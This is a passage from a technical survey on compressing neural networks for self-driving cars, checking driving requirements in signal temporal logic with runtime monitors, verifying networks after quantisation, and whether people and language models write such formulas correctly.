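The method needs no retraining, which is its main practical advantage. Two other methods saved more energy, 30% and 22.5% on average, but lost over 4% accuracy on every network. The comparison is uneven because both rely on retraining to recover accuracy, and Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos did only part of that retraining. One of these methods took more than two days to produce a solution for AlexNet on a server with two GPUs.

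The savings also depend on the chip. On BitFusion, an accelerator that supports only 2, 4 and 8 bits, the savings for the medium formula were 12.54% instead of 16.78%.

### What a passing network has shown

Whether a network satisfies φ_C depends on both the test images and their order. In the ten-batch example, swapping one of the five lost images in batch 7 for an unaffected image from batch 4 leaves four lost images in batch 7 and two in batch 4. φ_C is then true, although the network and the set of images are unchanged. Image order is meaningful in a drive but arbitrary in a shuffled collection of photographs.

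New images can also change whether a compressed network satisfies the formula. The search deliberately ends near the boundary and selects networks by their performance on the same images it searches with, so some pass by luck. The 2022 search used a quarter of each dataset. A fair check would evaluate the formula on images not used in the search.

Accuracy per batch counts all mistakes equally, so an improvement on one image can cancel a new mistake on another. If the compressed network misses a stop sign but correctly labels a dog that the original got wrong, the accuracy difference c − b is 0. A driving engineer would at least want a separate signal for each class that matters, based on recall rather than overall accuracy.

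A car that processes one picture at a time has batches of one image. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos recommend dropping the I_max condition in that case, since each batch can only be right or wrong. The remaining average limit and X% condition do not prevent a run of misses on the same sign. For video, a requirement like R2 is more useful because it limits how long the network may miss a visible object.

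The formulas contain no limit on running time, and nobody drove a car with the compressed networks, even in simulation. Error on stored images can be a poor guide to closed-loop behaviour. *LoopQ* (2026) quantised models that control robots from camera images. Their error on stored frames ranged from 0.2% to 3.6% depending on the quantisation method, yet they succeeded equally often when controlling the robot. Tests on stored frames also did not reveal a numerical overflow in one of the methods.

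### Fewer bits are not always faster

*TOGGLE* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) applies the method to language models, which have largely replaced image classifiers as the hard case for compression. Its STL formulas require the compressed model to stay close to the original at every step of a text, for example in the probabilities it gives to the next word. A search guided by robustness shrank the 2023 model Mistral 7B by up to 68.8%. The guarantee likewise covers only the prompts in the evaluation set.

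Khalil and Hoque did not measure energy. They estimated the cost of each part of the model as

$$\text{cost} \propto (1 - p)\cdot\frac{\text{bits}}{16}$$

where p is the share that pruning removes. By this formula, going from 16 bits to 8 always halves the cost. Real hardware may do the opposite. *LoopQ* measured 14 quantised versions of one robot-control model on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, and all 14 were slower than the 16-bit version. Quantisation reduced memory use but raised both running time and energy, because the chip had to unpack the small numbers before it could compute with them. The choice of software for running the model changed its speed more than any quantisation method did.

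Engineers now tend to quantise driving networks selectively and combine quantisation with other changes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a method that leaves some operations unquantised because the accelerator could not speed them up, and sets the rounding scales from 256 frames of simulated driving. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports cutting the running time of a large driving model to 151.4 ms, which raised its rate from 1.4 to 6.6 decisions a second. Quantisation was the last of several steps, and better use of the GPU alone removed 28.4% of the time.

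Energy and delay have to be measured on the edge hardware itself, because a count of bits or operations cannot show that a network meets the car's requirements.

### Choosing a network while the car drives

Networks are compressed in advance, but the time and power available can change from one second to the next. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos store three versions of each network, with average accuracy losses of up to 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the user switches between them manually. On ResNet-18, the energy saving ranged from 13.7% for the most accurate version to 38.38% for the least accurate.

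An older system made that decision automatically. Wan, Santriaji and colleagues (2019), in *ALERT*, ran 42 image classifiers on one server and found that the fastest was almost 18 times as fast as the slowest, while the most accurate had about one-eighth the error rate of the least accurate. ALERT chooses among such networks, and at the same time sets a cap on the processor's power. For each input it solves a problem of this form:

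$$\min\ \text{energy} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{accuracy} \geq Q,\ \ \text{time} \leq T$$

It can also maximise accuracy under a limit on energy. To predict running times, it multiplies the time measured in advance for each network and power cap by a slowdown factor, which it updates after every input. If another program starts to compete for the processor, the factor rises for all networks at once. ALERT treats the factor as random, so it can calculate the probability p that a network with accuracy q finishes before the deadline. The expected accuracy is then

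$$p\,q + (1-p)\,q_{\text{fail}}$$

where q_fail is the accuracy of a random guess, which takes the place of a late answer. Wan and colleagues give an example with q_fail near zero. A large network has an accuracy of 98% and is on time in 97% of cases, and a small one has 95% and 99.9%. The expected accuracies are 0.951 and 0.949, so ALERT picks the large network. If running times become more erratic and the probabilities fall to 95% and 99.5%, the small network wins by 0.945 to 0.931. (The paper misprints the last figure as 0.941, which does not affect the choice.)

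Choosing the large network is questionable for a car, because it gains 0.2 points of expected accuracy but misses 30 deadlines in 1,000 instead of one. An engineer can rule out this choice by setting a minimum for p. ALERT gives only probabilistic guarantees and does not model safety. When safety is a high priority, as in driving, Wan and colleagues suggest setting a high accuracy requirement or removing the energy limit. ALERT also handles only one network at a time, whereas a car runs several.

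Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, test the trade-off in a closed loop. Their network can process the camera image at full size or at three-quarters of its width and height. The smaller size needs roughly 56% as much computation in the image-processing layers. Both sizes share nearly all the weights, so the car doesn't have to store two networks. Only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network, have a separate copy for each size.

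For each configuration, the car drove four routes in two simulated CARLA towns with three levels of traffic, 12 runs in all. Smaller images caused many more red-light violations, since traffic lights take up few pixels. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed nearly all its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms at most one run in 12 reached its destination.

Weng and Yun therefore let the car use small images by default and switch to full size within 5 m of a traffic light:

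| Image size and delay | Runs with a collision (of 12) | Red lights run, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 50 ms | 2 | 42 |
| Full, 100 ms | 1 | 14 |
| Switching, 50 and 100 ms | 0 | 15 |
| Small, 100 ms | 3 | 43 |
| Full, 150 ms | 7 | 18 |
| Switching, 100 and 150 ms | 0 | 17 |

Switching prevents nearly as many red-light violations as full-size images do, without the collisions that come with their longer delay. The evidence on collisions is weaker than that on red lights, because the switching car had no collisions in 12 runs and its true rate could still be as high as 22%. The switching car still ran more than one red light per run, so it would fail any formula that forbids crossing on red.

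The simulator supplied the distance to the light, and the delay was artificial. A real car could get the distance from a map, as Weng and Yun suggest, but would need to switch earlier. With a delay of 100 ms and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 5 m only if it is travelling at about 7 m/s (26 km/h) or less. The sharp decline near 150 ms is specific to this network, since the Autoware vehicle described earlier drove with an average delay of 520 ms. A modular car can keep following its last planned path while it computes the next one, but this network steers directly from an image that is already out of date.

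### A proof does not survive compression

If an engineer has proved that a network labels a stop sign the same way under any small change to the image, the proof no longer applies after compression, because the compressed network is a different function. For example, if the original network gives "stop sign" a score of 2.03 and "speed limit" 2.01, rounding both to the nearest quarter produces a tie. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) identifies inputs near such boundaries between classes as the ones where quantisation can void a formal guarantee.

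Rounding can invalidate a proof about a network even without compression. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. A computer that works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, because it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be correct about the exact mathematical network and wrong about the same network on real hardware. They see fixed-point arithmetic, which many quantised networks use, as a possible solution because its rounding error has a known limit.

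One solution is to verify the compressed network directly, in the arithmetic that the car will use. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this is NP-complete for a fixed number format and requirements written as linear inequalities, as it is for networks with exact arithmetic. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since one can run the network on it, but finding one is hard. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so n such neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off". The problem becomes harder, at least in theory, if the number format is part of the input and the requirements refer to individual bits.

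Verification tools for exact networks are more developed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest that compares the tools' speed and the size of network they can handle. The organisers run all entries on Amazon's cloud computers with networks in a standard file format. To apply such a result to a car, an engineer would still have to account for the arithmetic of the chip in the vehicle.

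The other solution is to prove that the compressed network stays close to the original. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, did this for pruning. If a verifier shows that the input to a ReLU is never positive, the neuron always outputs 0 and can go without any effect on the result. If the input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, a straight line can replace the neuron with an error of at most

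$$\frac{-l\,u}{2(u-l)}$$

For a neuron whose input lies between −0.1 and 1, that is 0.045. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the method removed up to 71% of the network and kept the outputs within a set tolerance.

A proof about the original network still holds after compression if the scores change by less than the proof's margin allows. Suppose the original network always scores "stop sign" at least 0.2 above every other label, and pruning changes no score by more than 0.05. The lead can shrink by at most 0.1, so the compressed network still gives the right label. The 0.05 limit must hold for every input the proof covers, which is a much stronger condition than a small loss on test images.

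Lahav and Katz's 2021 results concern small networks. More recently, *MUC-G4* (2025) covers incremental verification for compressed networks, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) covers the error that quantisation adds.

### Two networks for one car

An invented example shows how the limits on accuracy, delay and power interact. A car drives at 17.9 m/s towards a stop sign that becomes visible at 45 m. It brakes at 6 m/s², which takes 26.7 m, and its camera delivers ten frames a second. The car must therefore begin to brake within (45 − 26.7)/17.9 = 1.02 s of the sign coming into view. With L for the delay from picture to braking and P for the computer's power in watts, the requirement is

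$$\Box\big(\uparrow\!\textit{visible} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,\,1.02-L]}\,\textit{detected}\big) \wedge \Box(P \leq 60)$$

Every tenth of a second that the network needs for its computation costs it one look at the sign. Network A is large and accurate, and B is a compressed version of it:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay L | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Recall in a single frame | 95% | 85% |
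| Distance needed to stop | 35.7 m | 32.1 m |
| Time left for detecting the sign | 0.52 s | 0.72 s |
| Frames certain to fall within that time | 5 | 7 |
| Misses the sign throughout, if errors are independent | 3 in 10 million | 17 in 10 million |
| Misses the sign throughout, if errors repeat in every frame | 5% | 15% |
| Power | 75 W | 40 W |

A misses the sign less often in both cases, so its higher recall more than makes up for the two lost frames. To match A, B would need a recall of about 88% if errors were independent and 95% if they repeated.

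The result reverses when the sign comes into view late, for example from behind a parked van. If it first becomes visible at 35 m, A cannot stop in time even if it recognises the sign in the first frame. B still gets at least one usable frame and stops in at least 85% of cases. A requirement on accuracy alone would select A for this road.

The power limit excludes A, which leaves B. If the designers allow the car to miss one sign in 100,000, B meets that limit and every other requirement on the list, provided its errors are independent. If its errors always repeat from frame to frame, it misses about one sign in seven. Real errors lie between these cases, as in the fog and ambulance tests. If 70% of misses lead to another miss in the next frame, A misses 1.2% of signs and B 1.8%, both more than a thousand times the limit. Slightly higher recall or a few more frames would not close that gap.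 The car needs information whose errors have other causes, such as a map or a second type of sensor.

A may become possible again if the 60 W limit applies to average power instead of power at every moment. Readle's power rule also didn't specify which it meant. A car that runs A for a tenth of the time and B for the rest draws 43.5 W on average, so it could use A near junctions, much as Weng and Yun's car uses larger images near traffic lights. The car would need a map to know when to switch. But a map that marks the junction can also include the stop sign, and the car could then brake for the sign without recognising it. The network matters most for signs that are missing from the map, such as temporary ones at roadworks, and the car would have no cue to switch to A for those.

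## Checking the formulas on board: a monitor on a Raspberry Pi

A compressed network can meet every limit on its test images and still fail on the road, so engineers also want to check the formulas while the car drives. The runtime monitor that does this also needs computing time and power. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a monitor that ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small $55 computer, in the boot of a car and checked 60 formulas 85 times a second.

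SENTIL also addresses a weakness of ordinary STL, which treats every reading as exact. Suppose a rule requires a gap of at least 30 m and the sensor measures 30.5 m. The formula is true with a robustness of +0.5, but if the sensor is often wrong by half a metre, the real gap may be too short. Probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL) lets the engineer set a minimum probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\geq 0.99}\big(\Box_{[0,10]}(d \geq d_{\min})\big)$$

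This formula requires a probability of at least 99% that the gap d stays at or above d_min for the next ten seconds.

### From one reading to many possible signals

Before the drive, the engineer collects sensor readings together with the true values. SENTIL subtracts each true value from its reading to get the error, or divides the reading by the true value if the sensor's errors grow with the quantity it measures. It then fits a distribution to the errors, such as a normal curve or a mixture of several, or draws at random from the recorded errors.

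On the road, SENTIL draws N errors for each new reading and uses them to compute N possible true values. It computes the formula's robustness for each value and reports the share with positive robustness. For example, suppose the formula requires a gap of at least 30 m, the reading is 30.5 m, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. About 84% of the possible gaps are then at least 30 m, so a 99% requirement fails even though the reading satisfies the plain STL formula.

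Each possible value should be the reading minus an error, but Quansah and Bonnah describe this step only as applying the noise model to the reading. Whether the errors are added or subtracted doesn't matter if they are symmetric around zero. But if the sensor reads half a metre too long on average, adding the errors would make the estimated gap a metre too long on average.

Formulas that cover a stretch of time also depend on how the errors in successive readings are related. As described, SENTIL draws new errors for every reading. Suppose that, judged by any single reading, the gap is sufficient with a probability of 99%. The probability that it is sufficient for a full ten seconds is then:

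| Readings per second | Errors independent | Same error throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 99% |
| 85 | 0.02% | 99% |

If the noise model treats errors as independent, a faster sensor makes the same drive look more dangerous. Errors in measured distances can persist from one reading to the next, as missed detections do, and the noise model would need memory to represent this.

Checking a formula about the next ten seconds also requires a prediction. In a 15-minute simulated drive with the Apollo driving system, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision for ten seconds fell to 94% at a crowded junction. The car was within its lane limits, so an ordinary check of its current lane position would not have raised an alarm. The car slowed down, and the probability was back above 99% within 1.8 seconds. Quansah and Bonnah attribute the drop to uncertainty about where the pedestrians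 would walk, but don't explain how SENTIL predicts their paths.

They also say that no practical tool for checking PrSTL at run time existed before theirs. The closest predecessor is ProbSTL, a logic that Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, developed for robots such as delivery drones. A drone whose estimated position is just outside a no-fly zone may still have a 10% or 40% chance of being inside it, depending on how uncertain the position is. ProbSTL takes such probabilities from the robot's position estimate rather than from sampling, which Tiger and Heintz consider typically too slow for real-time use. It checks a formula by rewriting it after each reading, so "stop within 3 seconds" becomes "stop within 2 seconds" if the car is still moving a second later.

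In the original 2016 PrSTL, a probability applies to a single inequality at a single time, whereas SENTIL can apply one to a whole temporal formula. For example, a gap that has a 99% chance of being sufficient at every moment satisfies □ℙ≥0.99(d ≥ d_min) but may fail ℙ≥0.99(□(d ≥ d_min)), as in the table.

### How many samples the monitor needs

SENTIL's answer is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the number of samples. To keep the error within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

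$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ln 40 = 3.689 divided by 0.0002 gives 18,445 samples. Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many, or about 1.84 million.

The bound holds whatever the true probability is, so it is looser than necessary for probabilities close to 0 or 1. SENTIL therefore also calculates a confidence interval from the samples. If 99% of 18,445 samples satisfy the formula, the 95% interval runs from 98.8% to 99.1%. With the same 99% and only a few hundred samples, the margin would be about one percentage point. Neither calculation accounts for errors in the noise model.

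Quansah and Bonnah do not state how many samples the Raspberry Pi took per reading, but it almost certainly took fewer than 18,445 for most of its probabilistic formulas, unless it had only a handful of them. On a server, SENTIL checked a formula over 100,000 readings in 8.1 to 17.1 ms, or about 0.08 to 0.17 microseconds per reading. At the faster rate, 18,445 samples take 1.5 ms. With 85 readings a second, the monitor has 11.76 ms per reading for all its formulas, so even at the server's speed it could check at most seven probabilistic formulas with that many samples.

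Probabilities below one in a million are even harder to estimate on board. For these, SENTIL concentrates the simulation on runs that come close to the rare event. In a test with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, this took 8.3 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. The method is useful at the design stage but too slow for braking decisions in a car.

### Keeping the cost per reading constant

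The robustness of "always" is the smallest value in its time window. A ten-second window at 85 readings a second contains about 850 values, and going through all of them for every sample and every new reading would take too long. SENTIL instead keeps a short list of values that could still become the minimum. When a new value arrives, it

- removes values from the front of the list that are too old for the window,
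- removes values from the back that are larger than the new one,
- adds the new value at the back.

The first value on the list is then the minimum. Here is an example with a window of three readings, where each value is the gap minus the required gap, in metres:

| New value | List afterwards | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3, 6 | 3 |

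When the 3 arrives, the monitor can discard the 5, because the 3 is smaller and will stay in the window longer. In the last row, the 2 is too old to stay in the window. Quansah and Bonnah proved that this method always gives the correct minimum and checked the proof with the Lean 4 theorem prover.

Each value enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the average number of operations per reading does not grow with the window length. A single reading can still take many operations if it clears a long list. Quansah and Bonnah say the number of operations doesn't depend on the values, which is true only on average.

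In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) report independent timings for the same technique. In their monitor, the time per reading for "always" stayed constant as the window grew to 5,000 readings. The technique does not help with "until", for which the time per reading grew in proportion to the window.

They compared their monitor with RTAMT, an established open-source tool that Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe. These are times per reading on a laptop, in microseconds:

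| Formula | MSTLO | RTAMT |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" over 1,000 readings, with a response due within 100 | 0.29 | 4.8 |
| "Until" over 1,000 readings | 4.4 | 218 |

RTAMT gives its verdict at the end of the formula's time window. It rewrites "a grant follows a request within 5 seconds" as "if there was a request exactly 5 seconds ago, there has been a grant since". MSTLO can also give a verdict as soon as the outcome is certain, so a car that stops one second into the window passes immediately.

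Before the verdict, MSTLO can also report the range of robustness values that are still possible, which shows how the drive is going. For the first formula in the table, this takes 469 microseconds per reading instead of 0.29. Sixty such formulas would take 28 ms per reading on the laptop, more than twice the time available on the Raspberry Pi.

### Two hours on the road

The test drive lasted 120 minutes and covered 87 km of city streets and motorways. The monitor used 12.3 MB of memory, and the Raspberry Pi drew less than 4 W. In each of the 612,000 cycles, the monitor checked all 60 formulas within the limit of 11.76 ms, taking 9.57 ms on average and 11.09 ms at most. It was therefore busy 81% of the time, which left little room for more formulas or samples.

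The monitor's delay matters little compared with that of the perception system. In 11 ms, a car at 10 m/s travels 11 cm. With the Sony Honda computer described earlier, the car would travel about 3 m between the camera exposure and the planner's output.

The monitor found 23 violations. In three of them, the probability of avoiding a collision fell below its threshold while the car merged in dense traffic. Quansah and Bonnah do not compare the violations with an independent record of the drive, so the numbers of false alarms and missed violations are unknown. If every violation had triggered the emergency stop described earlier, the car would have stopped about every five minutes. A monitor that may trigger a stop needs separate formulas for real emergencies.

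The test is hard to repeat because Quansah and Bonnah describe the formulas only by type, such as lane keeping, following distance, acceleration and collision probability. They do not list the 60 formulas or identify the vehicle.

The missing list also makes their comparison with RTAMT hard to judge. They write that RTAMT needs 47 ms for equivalent STL formulas on the same hardware and so exceeds the limit of 11.76 ms "by a factor of 47", but the correct factor is about four. The 47 ms comes from their simulator test, where readings arrived 500 times a second, and they report no measurement of RTAMT on the Raspberry Pi. At the laptop speeds in the table, RTAMT would take 0.3 ms for 60 formulas of the first kind and 13 ms for 60 of the second. Whether it could keep up on the Pi depends on the formulas. RTAMT has no probability operator, so it could not have replaced SENTIL for the probabilistic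 formulas.

### Objects the monitor never receives

SENTIL received its data from the car's own perception system, so when the network misses a pedestrian, no formula is violated, as with the missed stop sign in the first section. Adding noise to the readings doesn't help, because a missed pedestrian has no reading.

In simulation, the monitor can use true positions instead. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros used RTAMT to check whether a car with adaptive cruise control kept the RSS distance. With one controller setting, the car stood too close to the car in front for more than 300 simulation steps at a traffic light. With another, it briefly came slightly too close and then corrected the gap.

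Their formula assumes a reaction time of one simulation step (0.05 s). At 17.9 m/s, with their values for acceleration and braking, it requires a gap of 41.5 m. For a car with the Autoware vehicle's average delay of 0.52 s, the required gap would be 67.6 m. The same monitor in that car would raise no alarm at 50 m, even though the gap would be too short, so its constants have to match the vehicle.

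Yamaguchi and colleagues monitored perception, planning and control separately on a simulated Toyota household robot. When they deliberately broke the planner, the planning formula failed before the formula that forbids collisions, which pointed to the faulty part. The perception formula requires the error in an object's position to fall below 0.1 m at least once every five seconds. Evaluating it on a real road requires another source for the true position.

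RTAMT can at least flag rules that never applied. The engineer marks some signals as inputs, such as the report of a stop sign, and others as outputs, such as the car's speed. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, a request counts only if its signal reaches 3, and the signal peaks at 2. Ordinary robustness is +1, which looks like a comfortable pass. Output robustness is infinite, because no change in the system's response could break a rule that never applied. On the road, an infinite value over an hour would show that the stop-sign rule had not applied in that time, but not whether there were no signs or the network had missed them all.

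Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor cannot detect such errors directly, because the true list of objects is unavailable during the drive. It has to rely on indirect evidence, which they say can come from consistency over time, a second sensor, knowledge about the world (such as the laws of motion) or the internal workings of the network.

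The comparison with a second sensor, which the section on perception requirements described for a laser scanner, can be written as a bounded response:

$$\Box\big(\textit{radarObject} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,0.3]}\,\textit{listedObject}\big)$$

Whenever the radar detects something in the car's path, the perception system must list an object there within 0.3 s. The monitor can check this rule only if the radar signal reaches it without passing through the camera's network. The monitor also raises an alarm for harmless radar echoes, such as those from a metal plate in the road.

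Monitors that examine the network itself check for signs that an image is unlike the training data. The network's own confidence is a poor sign. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence above 95%.

Another method records which neurons in a layer are active. In a layer of four neurons, the pattern 1010 means the first and third are active. Before the drive, the engineer stores every pattern that the training images produce, say 1010, 1000 and 0110. If a new image produces 0101, which differs from each of these in at least two places, the monitor reports the image as unusual. Cheng and colleagues describe storing the patterns in a binary decision diagram, the structure that Readle uses for requirements. A lookup takes time proportional to the number of neurons,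 however many patterns the diagram contains.

An unusual pattern does not always mean an error, and the network can also be wrong when the pattern is familiar. The method is suited to detecting snow or a strange camera angle, but it may not react to a pedestrian in dark clothing on an ordinary street, because training images could have produced the same pattern.

### Formulas over images

Kapoor and colleagues propose Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which doesn't require a list of objects. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as an empty robot gripper. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The predicate "the gripper is empty" is true if the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most ε. ETL formulas combine such predicates with LTL operators.

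In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The formula "the gripper is always empty" has a robustness of 0.409 − 0.427 = −0.018. The formula fails at the fourth frame, when the robot has grasped an object.

Kapoor and colleagues choose ε in one of two ways. The first uses labelled frames and picks the value with the best F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall. The second uses conformal prediction to avoid missed detections. For each of n labelled runs, it records the largest distance at which the situation was really present, then sorts these values and sets ε to the k-th smallest, with

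$$k = \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, that is the 37th. In a new run of the same kind, the probability is then at least 90% that the predicate holds in every frame where it should. This guarantee does not limit false alarms. Since k cannot exceed n, a probability of 99.9% requires at least 999 labelled runs, and 99.999% requires at least 99,999.

The test closest to driving used a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer:

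| Predicate | Precision and recall, best F1 | Precision and recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|
| Has reached the goal | 87%, 83% | 79%, 93% |
| Is near the obstacle | 69%, 94% | 70%, 92% |

The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal but lowered precision. For the obstacle, which matters more for safety, it lowered recall slightly, and about three in ten of the frames it flagged were false alarms.

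On simulated robot arms, ETL with the best-F1 threshold averaged an F1 score of 0.817, against 0.790 for the best competing method. With the conformal threshold, it scored 0.789. On five recordings of real robots, ETL scored 0.813 and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.390. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so this comparison is out of date.

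In fifteen other recordings, the predicate for "the robot has released the object" was true in every frame where it should have been, but only 16% of the frames it flagged were correct. A gripper that is open before it grasps an object looks much the same as one that has just let go.

Kapoor and colleagues did not test ETL on road driving, where similar confusions are likely. An empty crossing and one with a distant pedestrian may differ in only a few pixels, so their embeddings could be almost identical. If the embeddings came from the driving network itself, the monitor could also miss the same things the network misses. A separate network would avoid some of these errors, but it too would have to run on the edge hardware. The experiments ran on two NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics cards, so it is unclear whether ETL would fit within a car's power limit.

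## Whether people and language models get the formulas right

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly and still check the wrong thing, because the formula may not mean what its author intended. Several of the published formulas in earlier sections have this problem. Whoever approves a formula has to work out which drives it accepts, which is difficult even when the formula covers a single stop sign.

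### Three formulas for one stop sign

Each of these is a plausible way to write "stop at the stop sign":

$$A:\ \Box(\textit{seen} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{stopped})$$

$$B:\ \neg\textit{cross}\ W\ \textit{stopped}$$

$$C:\ \Box\big(\textit{arrive} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{cross}\ W\ (\textit{stopped} \wedge \textit{atLine}))\big)$$

*seen* is true when the network reports a stop sign, and *arrive* is again the moment when the line comes within 15 m. *cross* is the moment when the car crosses the line, and *atLine* means that the line is less than 1 m ahead. The operator W is a weaker "until": p W q requires p to stay true until q comes true, or forever if q never does. (With the ordinary "until", a car that turned into a driveway 10 m before the line and parked there would violate C.)

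A requires the car to stop at some time after the network reports a sign. B forbids the car to cross a line before it has stopped. C requires a stop at the line after every arrival. A car that stops properly at one sign and drives on satisfies all three, so that drive doesn't help a reviewer choose between them. These do:

| Drive | Events in order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 30 m before the line, then drives through | seen, stopped, arrive, cross | true | true | false |
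| Stops at one sign, rolls through the next | seen, arrive, stopped at line, cross, seen, arrive, cross | false | true | false |
| Network never reports the sign | arrive, cross | true | false | false |

All three drives break the rule, but only formula C rejects them all. B has no "always" in front, so the first stop of the day satisfies it, whatever the car does later. A holds vacuously in the last drive. B and C reject that drive only if *arrive* and *cross* come from a map or an outside recording, not from the network.

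### How well people judge formulas

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can spot such differences. Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and the rest came from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 STL specifications for a grid-based game of capture the flag, in which a blue player must bring a flag home without getting too close to stationary red players. Participants first learned the rules and notation and answered practice questions with feedback.

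Each specification had three possible answers: valid, if every plan that satisfied it won the game; invalid, because no plan could satisfy it; or invalid, because some plan satisfied it and lost. Participants saw the specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean toward answering "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A reviewer could approve A or B in the same way.

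The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole explanation. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely, and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Only 13 participants counted as familiar with formal methods, so the study is weak evidence about specialists. Siu and colleagues also warn against applying the percentages directly to real robots, whose users would probably know the system better and have more to lose from a mistake. Still, their finding undercuts the common claim that temporal-logic specifications are interpretable. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none had tested it on people other than the authors.

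In a follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested a teaching method on 55 people, who each judged ten specifications for a similar game as "valid" or "invalid". One group had to support each answer with three winning example routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". A second group did the same, and a program checked that their routes satisfied the specification. The control group only gave answers.

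| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Control | 62% |
| Example routes, no feedback | 66% |
| Example routes with feedback | 67% |

The differences are not significant. Accuracy looks better than in the earlier study, but guessing alone gives 50% here. The task for "valid" may also have contributed to the problem. Three winning routes provide little evidence about whether a losing one exists, just as three proper stops would not reveal the faults in A and B.

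Restricting people to a fixed set of English phrases, each with a formal meaning, helps only partly. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues found that readers' intuition often matched the formal meaning of such phrases, but in some edge cases it misled even people who had studied logic.

### What industrial requirements need

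Simple formulas should be easier to get right, so it matters how complicated real requirements are. Bögli, Rohani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logics Meet Real-World Software Requirements*, took 89 requirements from SpaceWire, a standard for data links on board spacecraft. For each one, a logician looked for the most natural formula in the simplest logic that could express it:

| Form of the requirement | Number |
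|---|---|
| A condition that always holds (a single □) | 32 |
| LTL with further operators | 39 |
| MTL with bounded time intervals | 15 |
| STL | 3 |

Over a third of the 89 requirements need only one "always". If time advances in fixed steps, 86 of them can be written in LTL. The other three are about data rates, which are real-valued signals. A car would probably have a larger share of requirements about real-valued signals, since many of its rules involve speeds and distances.

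The study shows which logic temporal requirements need, but not how much of a whole standard temporal logic can express. Bögli and colleagues included a requirement only if it described behaviour over time, with words such as "until" or "before". They left out performance requirements, such as the range of voltages a receiver must tolerate. They would also have excluded a limit on a neural network's recall or power consumption.

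Even a short formula by a specialist can go wrong. One SpaceWire requirement is that a port must run at 10 ± 1 Mb/s until it is set to a different rate, and the printed formula is

$$\Box\big((9 \leq S \leq 11)\ U\ \textit{setDifferentRate}\big)$$

where S is the data rate. If *setDifferentRate* is true only at the moment of the change, the "always" applies the rule again in the next state, and a port that has just switched to 100 Mb/s violates it. The formula is right only if *setDifferentRate* stays true from then on. This is the same trap as in the Highway Code formula in the first section, and nothing in the notation warns a reader about it.

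### Translating traffic law with a language model

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and traffic codes are long. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Its test set has 50 rules from German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and earlier research. The prompt contained a list of operators and two worked examples that broke a rule into parts before assembling the formula. The researchers ran each translation five times and took the most frequent answer.

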